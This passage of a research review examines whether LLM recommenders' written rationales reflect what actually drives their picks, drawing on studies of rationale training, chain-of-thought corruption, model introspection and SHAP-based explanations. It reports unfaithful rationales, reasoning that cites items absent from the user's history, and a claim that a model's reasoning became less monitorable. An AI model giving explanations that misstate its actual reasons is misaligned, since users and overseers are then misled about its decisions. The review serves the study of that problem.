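| Groceries, hit rate at 5 | 18.53 | 18.47 | 15.11 |
| Groceries, NDCG@5 | 12.58 | 12.91 | 8.91 |
| Office, hit rate at 1 | 5.14 | 2.59 | 3.15 |
| Office, hit rate at 5 | 16.11 | 14.54 | 13.76 |
| Office, NDCG@5 | 10.78 | 8.47 | 8.22 |

Park and colleagues state that LLM-Rec outperformed the existing methods on all three measures. LLM-Rec has a clear lead on office products, but on groceries S-DPO has a higher NDCG@5 and nearly the same hit rate at 5.

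A comparison of output formats gives more direct evidence of whether the rationale affects the recommendation. LLM-Rec ranked the right item first more often when it wrote a rationale before the item than when it gave only the item. It also beat a model that wrote a rationale first but hadn't been trained on rationales. The researchers conclude that rationales "actively improve" the model's performance and aren't only for interpretation.

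Writing the rationale evidently changed some recommendations, as the reason-first view predicts. However, the item-only version was at a disadvantage, because the model had been trained only on examples with a rationale before the item.

*OneReason Technical Report* (2026), from the OneRec team at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, gives evidence that whether written reasoning appears to help depends on what it is compared with. The team's recommender has a thinking mode, in which it writes reasoning first, and a direct mode. After supervised training, the model gave the right item a higher probability with its reasoning than in thinking mode cut off before any text. But that probability was still lower than in direct mode in all four areas tested (videos, adverts, live streams and products). Reasoning can therefore appear helpful only because the model does badly in thinking mode without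 it.

SK Telecom's other results provide less evidence about causes. GPT-4o, which had written the training rationales, graded 600 outputs from 0 to 3 and gave the top grade to 75.71 per cent of LLM-Rec's. That was about four percentage points more than for a Gemma model with 12 billion parameters, while LLM-Rec has one billion. The grades measured plausibility, and LLM-Rec had learned to copy GPT-4o's style.

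In an eight-week trial with real customers in 2025, people clicked on LLM-Rec's recommendations 1.48 times as often as on human-curated ones and 1.61 times as often as on those from an older machine-learning system. Only LLM-Rec's recommendations came with explanations, so the trial can't show whether people clicked more because the picks were better or because the text was more persuasive.

### Training rationales written with the answer known

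GPT-4o was given the purchase before it wrote the explanation, which is common practice. *Learning to Reason with Predictive Gains for Generative Recommendation* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes three stages in the usual training of recommenders that reason before they recommend. Developers first add item codes to an LLM's vocabulary and train it to predict the next item in a history. They then have another LLM write reasoning from the history and the correct next item, and train the recommender to produce that reasoning followed by the item. Finally, the recommender writes several pieces of reasoning for the same history, and reinforcement learning makes those that led to better recommendations more likely.

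Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *OneRec-Think*, used a variant of this for Kuaishou's short videos. Real viewing histories are long and messy, so they first picked out the past videos most similar to the one the user went on to choose. They showed their model only those videos and the chosen one, and asked it why someone who liked the past videos would choose that one. They then trained the model to write the same rationale, followed by the chosen video, from the full history.

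These training texts are rationalisations in the ordinary sense, because the model that wrote them started from the outcome and produced a reason to fit it, and nobody asked the user. If the user in the film example had gone on to watch *Heat*, GPT-4o could have written about a taste for serious, patient films with solitary heroes, and *Solaris* and *Moon* would have supported that just as well. OneRec-Think makes the reason seem to fit even better by selecting similar past items, which leaves out the parts of the history that don't match.

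In use, the recommender doesn't have the answer in its prompt, so its text isn't a rationalisation in quite the same way. But it has learned to imitate texts that another model wrote to fit a particular item, and an efficient way to write such a text is to choose the item first. Its internal values might already favour *Stalker* before it writes the word "slow", in which case the choice would come before the reasons, even though the title appears after them. Researchers could look for this by comparing the probabilities of the five titles before the text begins and after it ends.

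Accuracy figures from Li and colleagues give a rough idea of how much of a recommendation is settled before the model writes its reasons. On Amazon's film and television data, their recommender GainReason put the right item in its top five in 5.25 per cent of test cases without reasoning and 5.41 per cent with it. The reasoning may still have changed many individual lists, helping some users and hurting others, but it improved accuracy only slightly on average.

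### Rewarding a text for its effect

Two recommenders avoid rationales written with the answer already known. One of them, *R²ec* (You, Li and colleagues, 2025), uses no written examples of reasoning, on the grounds that the true reasons for people's purchases can hardly be obtained. The model writes several texts for each user, and reinforcement learning rewards each text according to how well the model then recommends the correct item. About 95 per cent of the reward depends on the item's rank, and the rest on how closely the model's final state matches the item.

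That final state is a list of numbers $h_T$, which the model computes after the last word of its reasoning. It compares $h_T$ with a similar list $h_v$ for every item in the catalogue, and the score is the product

$$s(v)=h_T\cdot h_v.$$

The text can therefore affect every item's score. The history can too, because the model computes $h_T$ from the prompt as well as the reasoning, so both routes described above affect the same scores.

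R²ec did roughly 15 per cent better on average than a version without reasoning. For musical instruments, it ranked the right item in the top five for 2.64 per cent of users, compared with 1.76 per cent for the other version. But the version without reasoning also lacked the reinforcement learning, so some of the gain may come from the training method rather than the text. The reward also doesn't depend on whether the text is accurate, so a false sentence that led the model to the right item would earn the same reward as a true one.

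The click predictor of Yu and colleagues goes further and rewards an explanation for having an effect. Let $y$ be 1 if the user liked the item and 0 if not, let $s$ be the predicted score with the explanation, and let $\tilde s$ be the score when the researchers replace the explanation with zeros. One of the two rewards in training is

$$R=1-|y-s|+|s-\tilde s|.$$

If the user liked the item and the score is 0.7 with the explanation and 0.5 without it, the reward is 1 − 0.3 + 0.2, or 0.9. If the explanation made no difference, the reward would be 0.7. This builds a swap test into training, but the last term rewards a change in either direction, so an explanation that lowered the score from 0.9 to 0.7 would also receive 0.9.

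The system predicts better than the conventional model it builds on. On film ratings, it had a 70% chance of scoring a film the user liked above one they didn't, compared with 62% for the conventional model and 50% for guessing. But one of the researchers' examples shows how a sentence can help produce a good prediction without giving the right reason. A reader had liked a nursery-rhyme book and books about crystals and gems. The system predicted that they would enjoy *Real Research*, a textbook on social science methods, saying it offered the sense of mystery and discovery they had found in *Jack and Jill*. The reader's review called it the right book but complained that the access code was missing and that their class had already started.

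Yu and colleagues count this as a success because the system predicted a positive attitude, with a score of 0.88, and the reader's attitude was positive. But this reader evidently needed a textbook, and the forecast "likely enjoy" may have raised the score by itself.

Even a text with a strong effect on a model may have less influence on what the user finally sees. OneRec-Think is too slow to reason while someone waits for the next video, so Kuaishou has it write the reasoning in advance, along with the first two of the three tokens that identify a video. A faster model without the reasoning then supplies the last token from up-to-date information. If the videos were films, the reasoning could lead to slow science fiction, and the faster model would choose between *Stalker* and *Ad Astra*. The rationale therefore can't fully explain the final choice. Time spent in the app rose by 0.159 per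 cent in a one-week trial, which Liu and colleagues consider substantial for a service of that size.

### Better recommendations without readable reasons

Training on rationales can improve a model's recommendations even if the model never writes a rationale before recommending. Developers often cite improved accuracy as evidence that the reasoning is real, but accuracy by itself doesn't show that written reasons are part of how the choice is made. In *RDRec*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2 extract each customer's preferences and each product's attributes from reviews written after the purchase. They trained a small model to generate these descriptions as one task and to recommend items as another. The small model recommends from identification numbers for users and items, without writing a rationale first.

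On sports goods, the extra training raised the share of cases with the right item in the top ten from 29.8 to 36.8 per cent when the task was to pick out items new to the user. When the task was to predict the next item in a sequence, the share rose only from 5.7 to 6.0 per cent. Wang and colleagues also report an "unfaithful reasoning" problem, in which the model misreads users' opinions of items that it correctly recommends. Training on reasoning text also improved the Kuaishou team's model in direct mode in several areas, though *OneReason Technical Report* cautions that this doesn't reveal the mechanism.

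Some recommenders reason without words. ReaRec, by Tang and colleagues, spends extra steps of computation on its internal numbers before it picks an item, without turning them into text. Because it produces no written rationale, its accuracy can't be evidence that a rationale is faithful.

Li and colleagues compared ReaRec, which doesn't write out its reasoning, with four earlier recommenders that do. On film and television data, ReaRec's NDCG@5 was 0.0418, near the middle of the other systems' range of 0.0413 to 0.0422. It did worse on industrial goods, with 0.0832 against 0.0878 to 0.0915, and on local businesses. The systems differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of writing out reasons. It does show that a recommender can match these systems on film and television data without writing any.

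The comparison in *OneRec-Think* has a similar problem. Liu and colleagues credit their system's lead over ReaRec to its text-based reasoning. For beauty products, OneRec-Think found the right item in its top five in 5.63 per cent of cases and ReaRec in 4.50. But in their own tests, a version without reasoning, trained only to connect item codes with ordinary language, reached 5.32 per cent, so reasoning accounts for about a quarter of the lead.

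### Adding the text one sentence at a time

GainReason offers a more direct measurement. Li and colleagues keep the history fixed and feed the reasoning back to the model sentence by sentence, each time computing the probability of the correct item $i^*$. Leaving aside an average over the tokens of the item's code, the gain from sentence $j$ is

$$g_j=\log P(i^*\mid x,z_1,\dots,z_j)-\log P(i^*\mid x,z_1,\dots,z_{j-1}).$$

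If the probability of *Stalker* rises from 0.20 to 0.30 after a sentence about science fiction, rises to 0.45 after one about slow pacing and falls to 0.40 after one about *Her*, the gains in log probability are 0.41, 0.41 and −0.12. They add up to the effect of the whole text.

With the earlier training methods, sentences helped about as often as they hurt. Turning reasoning on generally improved those recommenders on industrial goods, made them worse on films and television, and made little difference on local businesses. GainReason uses the gains as the training reward, and its reasoning helped in all three categories, by 2.3 per cent on films and television and by 5.8 and 7.4 per cent on the other two.

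In one case the researchers examined closely, an earlier recommender misidentified items in the user's history and treated the correct next item as something the user already had. Some of its statements about the user were correct but did not raise the probability of that item, even though a reader would naturally take them as reasons for the recommendation.

This is strong evidence that reasoning text can affect a recommender. It is limited as a test of explanations because it tracks the probability of the correct item, which may not be the one the model recommends. Someone who was recommended *Heat* would want to know which sentences had raised the probability of *Heat*. A developer could find this out with the same calculation on any model whose probabilities are available.

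Kuaishou's results show how much depends on training. The team took the model whose reasoning had lowered the probability of the right item and trained it further on only those of its own reasoning texts that had led to a correct recommendation. Reasoning then raised the probability in all four areas. For adverts, recall in the top eight (the share of users' actual next items that appear among the model's top eight recommendations) had been 1.56 per cent with reasoning and 3.02 per cent without. After the further training, it was 3.67 per cent with reasoning and 3.41 per cent without. Most of the benefit came from the first few segments of the text, so the later parts of a long rationale may have little effect on the choice.

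One of their side results suggests that a text can influence a recommendation without being accurate. The prompt told the model to reason only from the user's history, and the team measured what share of the items it mentioned actually appeared there. For products, that share fell by 14.59 percentage points during the same training that made the reasoning more useful. For videos and adverts, it rose by 2.50 and 4.27 points.

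### Corrupting the text

Researchers outside recommendation have edited models' reasoning more aggressively. The standard early work is *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), by Lanham and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. They cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes, paraphrased it or replaced it with filler, and checked whether the answers to multiple-choice questions changed. The models' reliance on the reasoning varied widely from task to task, and larger models often relied on it less. Filler didn't improve accuracy as reasoning did, which suggests that the gains didn't come from extra computation alone. This is some evidence that written reasons contribute to the answer, though the models tested predate today's training for long reasoning.

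von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested nine open-weight models that do have such training. They took problems in mathematics, science and logic that every model could solve, interrupted each model's reasoning at five points and altered it in one of seven ways. Some edits were harmless, such as a paraphrase or a correct step from another model. Others inserted random characters, a paragraph from Wikipedia, a false fact, a wrong step or the opening of reasoning on an unrelated topic. The model then carried on from the altered text, eight times for each edit, and counted as having recovered if at least five of the eight answers were right.

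The models usually recovered, and the larger ones recovered more reliably. When a paragraph about slavery and the American constitution interrupted a problem about a two-digit number, one model wrote that the paragraph was irrelevant and returned to the problem. It also rejected a false rule about multiplying by nine. Paraphrasing did the most consistent damage, although it kept the meaning. The paraphrases removed expressions of doubt such as "wait" and "let me check", and the models then continued in the same confident style and made more mistakes.

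A model's recovery from an error doesn't prove that its written reasoning has no effect on the answer. A model that writes "that's not quite right" and then works out the correct step is correcting its earlier text, and the new text may well determine the answer. The experiment shows that a single sentence often isn't decisive, because the model can return to the original problem and check. The paraphrase result raises a different problem for people who read the reasoning for its content. Small marks of hesitation affected the answers, and few of these readers would have listed them among the causes.

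OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning text of its newest model had become less monitorable, meaning less useful for following what the model is doing.

Neither the 2023 experiments nor those of von Recum and colleagues involved recommendation. The recommender studies described here add, shorten or remove the model's own text, which is a milder change than giving the model a contrary reason. An equivalent test for recommendation would be to replace "likes slow, thoughtful science fiction" with "likes car chases", keep the history of *Solaris*, *Moon*, *Arrival* and *Her*, and check whether the model recommends *Mad Max: Fury Road* instead of *Stalker*.

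A recommender might follow a false reason more readily than a model solving an equation would, because the false reason is harder to rule out. A model can check a false rule about multiplication and find that it is wrong, but a history of four slow films only makes a taste for car chases unlikely. If so, that would favour the view that the text helps to make the choice. It would also mean that a mistaken sentence about the user could lead directly to a bad recommendation.

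## The view that models can report what drives their choices

Some researchers think that a model can accurately describe what drives its choices, or can learn to. This is a stronger claim than that a reason-first model can use the text it has written, which requires no information about itself. If these researchers are right, a film recommender could tell a user how much weight it gives to pace, genre and popularity, and its answer would give facts about the recommender as well as the film. Sarkar's argument that models have no such information would then be wrong in at least some cases.

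This view is hard to test on an ordinary model, because nobody knows for certain what drives its choices. Suppose a model helps people choose flats and reports that it gives a lot of weight to quiet. It may be describing its own choices correctly, or it may be repeating the common opinion that quiet is good. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues avoided this problem by training models to have preferences that common sense couldn't predict.

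### Preferences drawn at random

The researchers invented 100 agents and gave them familiar names such as Macbeth and Thor. Each agent made only one kind of choice. Macbeth chose between condos, Thor between refrigerators, and other agents between loans or between vacations. The two options in each choice differed on the same five attributes, which for condos included floor area and ceiling height.

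For each agent, the researchers drew five weights at random between −100 and +100. A negative weight means that the agent wants less of something, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. If $w_i$ is the weight on attribute $i$ and $x_i$ is an option's value on that attribute, rescaled so that square feet and decibels can be added up, the agent picks the option with the higher score:

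$$\text{score}=\sum_{i=1}^{5}w_i\,x_i.$$

The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each agent, or 5,000 in all. Each example gave two options and the agent's choice. The training data never included the weights.

To find out what the models had learned, Plunkett and colleagues had each of them make 50 new choices for every agent. They then used logistic regression, a statistical method, to estimate the weights that best fit those either-or choices. The models had learned the preferences well, but not exactly. The estimated weights correlated with the original random weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship.

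Finally, the researchers asked the models to report the weights. The prompt presented two options and asked how heavily the model had weighted each attribute in deciding between them, on a scale from −100 to 100, without revealing the decision. Each request was a separate conversation, so the model couldn't infer its preferences from earlier choices. The researchers averaged the answers to ten such prompts for each agent and compared them with the weights estimated from the model's choices. A model's reports could therefore be accurate even if it hadn't learned the intended preferences exactly.

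### What a partly accurate report gets right

Suppose Macbeth's weights are 80 for quiet and −40 for size, and leave out the other three attributes. One condo has values of 0.9 for quiet and 0.5 for size, and the other has 0.4 and 0.2. Their scores are

$$80\times0.9-40\times0.5=52\qquad\text{and}\qquad 80\times0.4-40\times0.2=24.$$

Macbeth picks the first condo. Being quieter puts it 40 points ahead, and being larger costs it 12 of them.

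If the model reports weights of 60 and −10, it has both directions right and correctly puts quiet ahead of size, but it understates how much Macbeth dislikes space. Someone using the reported weights would still predict this choice correctly, because the first condo wins by 49 to 22. They would get a closer choice wrong if one condo had values of 0.7 and 0.9 and the other had 0.5 and 0.4. The real weights would favour the second by 24 to 20, but the reported ones would favour the first by 33 to 26.

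A report of 70 and +30 also predicts the original choice correctly, by 78 to 34, but it is a worse explanation because it would support a rationale such as "we picked this condo because it is quiet and spacious", when the extra space had counted against the condo.

### How accurate the reports were

The table gives the correlations between the weights the models reported and the weights estimated from their choices. "Instilled" preferences are the random ones from training, and "native" preferences are those the models already had.

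| Preferences and training | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Instilled, reports by the original model (control) | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Instilled, after learning the preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Instilled, after training in self-report | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Native, before training in self-report | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Native, after training in self-report | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The control makes the result persuasive. Plunkett and colleagues asked the same questions of the original models, which had not been trained on the agents' choices, and the answers were almost unrelated to the weights. So the fine-tuned models weren't just guessing what most people want in a condo. They had learned from examples alone to choose according to certain weights, and they could then estimate those weights in numbers, even though the examples never stated them.

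The reports were still rough. A correlation of 0.54 means that they account for about 29 per cent of the variation in the weights. This probably understates their accuracy a little, because the researchers estimated each agent's weights from only 50 choices, and errors in those estimates lower the correlation. But the researchers also averaged ten answers for each agent, so a user who asked once would probably get a less reliable report.

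A second round of fine-tuning improved the reports considerably. The researchers trained the models on correct reports for 50 of the agents and tested them on the other 50, then swapped the halves. Some of the gain may have come from learning what a correct report looks like, for instance that large negative weights are common. But this can't fully explain the final scores, because the training reports contained nothing about the test agents' weights. For comparison, Plunkett and colleagues note that the highest correlation found between people's reported and actual weights is about 0.80.

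The third experiment is the closest to ordinary recommendation. The researchers made up 100 new agents, such as Jean Valjean choosing between breakfast cereals, and gave the models no examples of what these agents liked. The models made 100 choices for each agent based on what they thought such a person would want, as a recommender does for someone it knows little about. Training on reports about the original agents raised the accuracy of reports about the new ones from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

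The training carried over, which is impressive, but this experiment lacks the safeguard that random weights gave the first two. Another language model might guess quite well how GPT-4o would choose cereal for Jean Valjean, because both learned from similar text. The researchers didn't test whether one could. The third experiment is therefore good evidence that the reports were accurate, but much weaker evidence that their accuracy came from introspection.

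### From general weights to one recommendation

A platform that has to publish its main ranking criteria under the Digital Services Act could use a recommender model's report of its general weights as a first draft. The platform would then have to check the draft against the model's recommendations.

A user who asks why a model recommended *Stalker* wants to know about that one choice. Plunkett and colleagues worded their prompts as questions about a particular decision, but they scored the answers against the pattern in 50 or 100 decisions. They did not test whether an answer was right about the decision in the prompt.

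One could try to calculate the reasons for a particular choice from the model's general weights, as with the 40 points for quiet and the 12 for size. This works if the model adds up weighted attributes. The researchers designed the agents to choose that way, but a film recommender may work differently. For example, it might favour slow films only when they are science fiction, and then no single weight for pace would be correct.

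The arithmetic also leaves out anything not on the list of attributes. The models had to answer with five numbers, one for each named attribute, so they had no way to report a habit of picking whichever option came first. A film recommender could likewise give accurate weights for pace and genre without mentioning that list order put *Stalker* ahead of *Ad Astra*.

Another difference is that training stored Macbeth's taste in the model's parameters, whereas an LLM recommender usually reads a user's history in the prompt. Whether a model can report how much *Solaris* counted compared with *Her* is a separate question.

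Plunkett and colleagues call their prompts introspection prompts because the prompts ask the model to introspect, but they say they didn't test whether it does. Fine-tuning a model to choose quiet condos might also have made it likely to say that it values quiet, without the model using any information about its internal processes when it answers. This may not matter to a user if the report is correct, but it should matter to a developer, because a model that learned a description alongside its choices may keep giving that description after later training changes the choices.

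### Whether a model predicts itself better than another model can

Researchers usually test whether a model draws on information about itself by comparing it with a second model. They train both on the same record of how the first model behaves, then ask both to predict the first model's behaviour in new cases. If the first model does better, it may have privileged access, meaning it can use information about itself that the second model can't get from the record.

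Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) introduced this version of the test in *Looking Inward*. They asked models about the short answers they would give to hypothetical prompts. For example, they asked for the second letter of the model's answer to a prompt ending "Near the summits of Mount". A model that might continue with "Fuji" should reply "u". They also asked whether the answer would start with a vowel, or whether it would favour making money over treating customers fairly. The models had to respond without writing any reasoning first.

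After training, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own answers correctly 48.5 per cent of the time. GPT-4o, generally the stronger model, predicted Llama's answers correctly 31.8 per cent of the time after training on the same examples of Llama's behaviour. With more examples, GPT-4o's accuracy levelled off at about 35 per cent, still well below Llama's. GPT-4o also predicted its own answers better than Llama predicted them. The older GPT-3.5 had almost no advantage in predicting itself.

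A further experiment, by Binder and colleagues, bears on the worry that a model may keep describing a habit it no longer has. They took a GPT-4o that had learned to predict its own behaviour and trained it on 1,000 ordinary answers from another company's model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which also changed how it answered other prompts. Its predictions at least partly kept up with the change, although none of the new training concerned predictions. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, they matched the new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 per cent.

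They suggest that the model does this by self-simulation, working out internally what it would answer and then extracting the second letter. This does use internal information, but it gives access to the answer and not to the reason for it. A recommender could correctly predict that its pick would begin with S, because it had in effect already picked *Stalker*, without having any information about whether taste or list order determined the pick. Plunkett and colleagues make the same criticism, which is why they tested weights instead of outputs.

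Self-simulation would also explain where the method failed. When the question concerned a long response, such as whether a film review they wrote would be positive, models did no better than always guessing the most common answer. A model can perhaps compute one word in advance, but not a whole review. GPT-4o was also slightly better than Llama at predicting whether Llama would change its answer if a user asked "Are you sure?" That result is discouraging for explanations, because the question is about what influences the model.

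Song, Hu and Mahowald object to the whole method in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025). Two models may each predict themselves better simply because they were trained on different data or have different built-in tendencies. Testing both directions, as Binder and colleagues did, shows that neither model is simply the better predictor, but it doesn't remove this objection.

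### Predicting the effect of a hint

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, went further and asked models about the causes of their answers. One of their tasks is similar to asking a recommender how list order affected its choice. They gave a model a multiple-choice question with a hint naming a random letter, such as "Hint: The answer is B", and asked how its answer would change without the hint. They determined the correct response by deleting the hint and running the model again.

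Each model learned to answer such questions about itself and about the other one. In the table, "full answer" is the percentage of cases in which the predictor correctly predicted both whether removing the hint would change the answer and what the new answer would be. "Changed or not" measures only the first prediction, using F1 scores, which balance missed changes against false alarms.

| Test | Model predicted | Predicting itself | Other model predicting it |
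|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers (Binder and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5 | 31.8 |
| Short answers (Binder and colleagues) | GPT-4o | 49.4 | 36.6 |
| "Are you sure?" (Binder and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 70B | 74.5 | 76.5 |
| Hint removed, full answer (Li and colleagues) | Qwen3 8B | 83.4 | 58.1 |
| Hint removed, full answer (Li and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B | 63.8 | 56.7 |
| Hint removed, changed or not (Li and colleagues) | Qwen3 8B | 87.0 | 70.5 |
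| Hint removed, changed or not (Li and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B | 74.2 | 71.3 |

Each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, Qwen by a wide margin. Li and colleagues found the same pattern when they replaced some of a model's internal values with values from a different sentence and asked how the output would change. Qwen correctly predicted its own output in 64.0 per cent of cases, while Llama correctly predicted Qwen's in 54.1 per cent.

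Their remaining task concerned features, which are patterns in a model's internal values that respond to a certain kind of text, such as the names of cities. They inserted a feature from Llama 3.1 8B into the input of an explainer model and trained the explainer to describe what the feature responds to. As explainers of Llama 3.1's features, Llama 3.1 itself scored 76.2 out of 100 and Qwen scored 70.3. But Llama 3, the previous version, scored 77.0. Llama 3 also did about as well as Llama 3.1 on complete sets of internal values, where Qwen did much worse.

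This gives some support to Song and her co-authors. Being the same model mattered less than having similar internal values, and Li and colleagues report that explainers generally did better the more their values resembled the target's. In this task, that is fairly clearly because the inserted numbers are in Llama's own format, which Qwen has to learn to translate before it can describe them. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B also did badly until the researchers trained a translation for it in advance. "Privileged" is therefore a slightly misleading word for this advantage, since a closely related model can share it.

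### Why the same two models gave different results

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, ran the comparison on the same pair, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, and found that on questions about either model, the other did as well as the model itself. The questions asked whether a specific edit to a prompt would change how often a model showed a given behavior, and most of the prompts came from real conversations with chatbots. For each model, the researchers trained both models on the same 23,944 questions about it, then tested them on roughly 1,400 to 1,500 new ones.

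They are unsure why their result differs from that of Li and colleagues, and offer two possible explanations. Privileged access may appear or disappear depending on the details of the test, as the "Are you sure?" result also suggests. Alternatively, a varied set of questions may need more training data. Both predictors have to learn how the target generally behaves before inside information could give one of them an edge. This takes little training when there is a single kind of hint, but with thousands of different behaviours, both models may still have been learning the general pattern.

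The two tests also gave the predictors different information, which may matter more than either of the other two differences. Karvonen and colleagues showed both predictors the target's response before asking about the edit. Li and colleagues showed only the question and the hint, and the predictor had to name the answer the target would give without the hint to get full marks. A model predicting itself can do this by answering the question, while a different model has to guess which questions the target gets wrong.

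The two tests also differed in the length of the responses. A single letter is easy to simulate, but the other test concerned how often a behaviour appeared across many written responses. If models predict their behaviour by simulating themselves, they should have an advantage in the first test and little or none in the second, which matches what Binder and colleagues found for single words and film reviews. The difference in scoring explains less. When the question was only whether the answer would change, which is closer to what Karvonen and colleagues asked, Llama's lead shrank to about 3 points but Qwen's was still more than 16. Hiding the responses in one test, or showing the original answers in the other, would help settle the matter.

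If self-simulation is the right explanation, film recommendation is a fairly favourable case, because the answer is short: one title from a list of five. A trained model might correctly predict whether it would still recommend *Stalker* if the list were reversed. Enough such predictions would add up to an account of what had influenced the choice. But an application can also reverse the list and run the model again, which takes little compute and doesn't depend on the model predicting itself correctly. Binder and colleagues concede that the same is true of their own tasks.

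The broader debate about introspection in language models is also unresolved. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) cites Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* and later papers, including *Can LLMs Introspect? A Reality Check* and *Emergent Introspection in AI Is Content-Agnostic*. The last title suggests a distinction between detecting an influence and identifying it. A model that could only detect that something had affected it would be of little help to someone asking why it picked *Stalker*.

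### Models without the training

Most of the good results come from models that researchers had specially trained to report on themselves. Before such training, GPT-4o correctly predicted its own short answers 32.6 per cent of the time, roughly what it would have scored by always giving the most common answer. In the hint experiment, removing the hint changed Qwen's answer in about two-thirds of the test cases, but the untrained Qwen predicted a change in only 8.6 per cent.

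All of these models are small or older, and newer ones may do better without help. But a developer who asks an ordinary LLM to recommend a film and give a reason is probably using a model without this kind of training, so the untrained results are a better guide to how much to trust that reason. The most encouraging untrained results are the 0.46 and 0.40 for native preferences, and common sense could account for much of both.

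A developer could add the training, but it might change the recommendations along with the reports, so that the model learns to describe an earlier version of itself. Karvonen and colleagues, however, kept a model's ordinary behaviour almost unchanged by penalising departures from it. The training also requires correct answers to learn from. Developers can get these by measuring the recommender, either by estimating its weights from many choices or by removing part of the prompt and running it again. Li and colleagues would keep measuring after the training. They regard a model's reports as a quick way to learn about it, but think people must always check those reports by more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

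## The view that explanations should come from measurements of the recommender

If people have to check a model's reports against measurements anyway, they could start with the measurements. Some researchers first calculate which inputs affected a recommendation and then ask an LLM to put the result into a sentence. The LLM doesn't need to know how the recommender works, because the calculation supplies the evidence.

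In most of this work, a separate recommender chooses the film and the LLM only writes the explanation. The explanation can still be wrong, because the measurement may miss what caused the recommendation or the LLM may misdescribe the measurement.

### Dividing a score among its causes

The best-known measurement is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017. It uses a rule from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its players. Here the features are the players, and the recommender's score is what they earn together.

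Suppose a recommender's score for *Stalker* depends on two features, the user's history of slow science fiction (A) and the film's place at the top of the candidate list (B). The score is 0.2 with neither feature, 0.5 with A alone, 0.3 with B alone, and 0.8 with both.

Adding A first raises the score from 0.2 to 0.5, a gain of 0.3. Adding A after B raises it from 0.3 to 0.8, a gain of 0.5. SHAP averages the two gains and gives A 0.4. B adds 0.1 if it comes first and 0.3 if it comes second, so it receives 0.2. The two shares add up to 0.6, the full increase from 0.2 to 0.8.

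With $n$ features there are more orders to average over. If $N$ is the set of all features and $v(S)$ is the score when only the features in $S$ are present, feature $i$ receives

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

In the example, an honest explanation would say that the recommendation depended mostly on the user's taste and partly on list order. That would improve on the model's own rationale for *Stalker*, which left out list order.

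However, a SHAP share doesn't measure how much the score would change without the feature. Removing A lowers the score by 0.5, from 0.8 to 0.3, although A's share is 0.4. The numbers differ because the two features add 0.2 more together than they do separately, and SHAP splits that 0.2 equally between them.

Whoever calculates the shares also has to decide what "without A" means. Deleting the viewing history could give different scores from replacing it with romantic comedies, and therefore different shares. The starting score of 0.2 isn't assigned to either feature. It might reflect the film's fame, which the explanation would then leave out.

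### From SHAP values to a sentence

In *FIRE*, Sani, Meskin and colleagues (2025) built a recommender around this calculation. For each user review, GPT-4.1-mini listed the need behind it and the feature of the item that had met or failed to meet that need. The researchers grouped similar phrases into clusters. For each cluster, the profile of a user or an item records how many reviews mention it and the sum of the ratings in those reviews. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, then predicts from the two profiles whether the user will feel positive, neutral or negative about the item.

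SHAP calculates how much each number contributed to that prediction. The system picks the numbers with the largest contributions, positive or negative, and looks up the names of their clusters. The LLM receives up to five names and the predicted attitude. Its instructions are to write no more than 20 to 30 words, mention at least one need and one feature, and explain how the feature meets or fails to meet the need.

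The prompt leaves out whether each feature raised or lowered the prediction, which the LLM needs to write an accurate sentence. Suppose the system predicts that a user will like *Stalker*, with shares of +0.4 for slow pacing, −0.3 for length and +0.2 for science fiction. The LLM would receive the three feature names without the signs, and an instruction to sound enthusiastic about a positive prediction. It could easily praise "a long, slow science-fiction film", presenting the film's length as a reason to watch it when length was the main factor against it.

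The two numbers for each cluster cause a similar problem. Slow pacing may affect the prediction because the user mentions it often or because of the ratings they gave when they mentioned it. In both cases, the LLM receives only the words "slow pacing".

Instructing the language model to connect a need with a feature can also lead it to make connections that the recommender never made. Sani and colleagues report some of these as failures. In one, the model wrote that an attentive concierge and spacious bathrooms match the guest's expectations for "quality and convenient dining". Each phrase may name something that influenced the prediction, but the SHAP values don't link bathrooms to dining.

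### What FIRE's evaluation measured

FIRE predicted attitudes about as well as competing systems. Its F1 score was 0.73 for hotels (the best competing score was 0.74), 0.72 for films and television (0.72) and 0.65 for restaurants (0.63). So a recommender built from nameable features can be about as accurate as one built from embeddings.

The tests of the explanations are weaker. In the main one, an LLM extracted a need and a feature from the user's own review and checked whether the generated explanation mentioned them. The closest competitor was PRAG, a system by Xie and colleagues that writes explanations from passages it retrieves from past reviews. The table gives the share of cases that matched.

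| Data | Needs, FIRE | Needs, PRAG | Features, FIRE | Features, PRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Films and television | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Restaurants | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.29 |

Sani and colleagues claim that FIRE consistently beats all the other systems. FIRE clearly led on films, but PRAG did slightly better on restaurant features and equally well on diners' needs.

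A bigger problem is that the comparison uses the user's review as the correct answer. The paper itself argues convincingly that a review records a user's opinion, not a recommender's reasoning.

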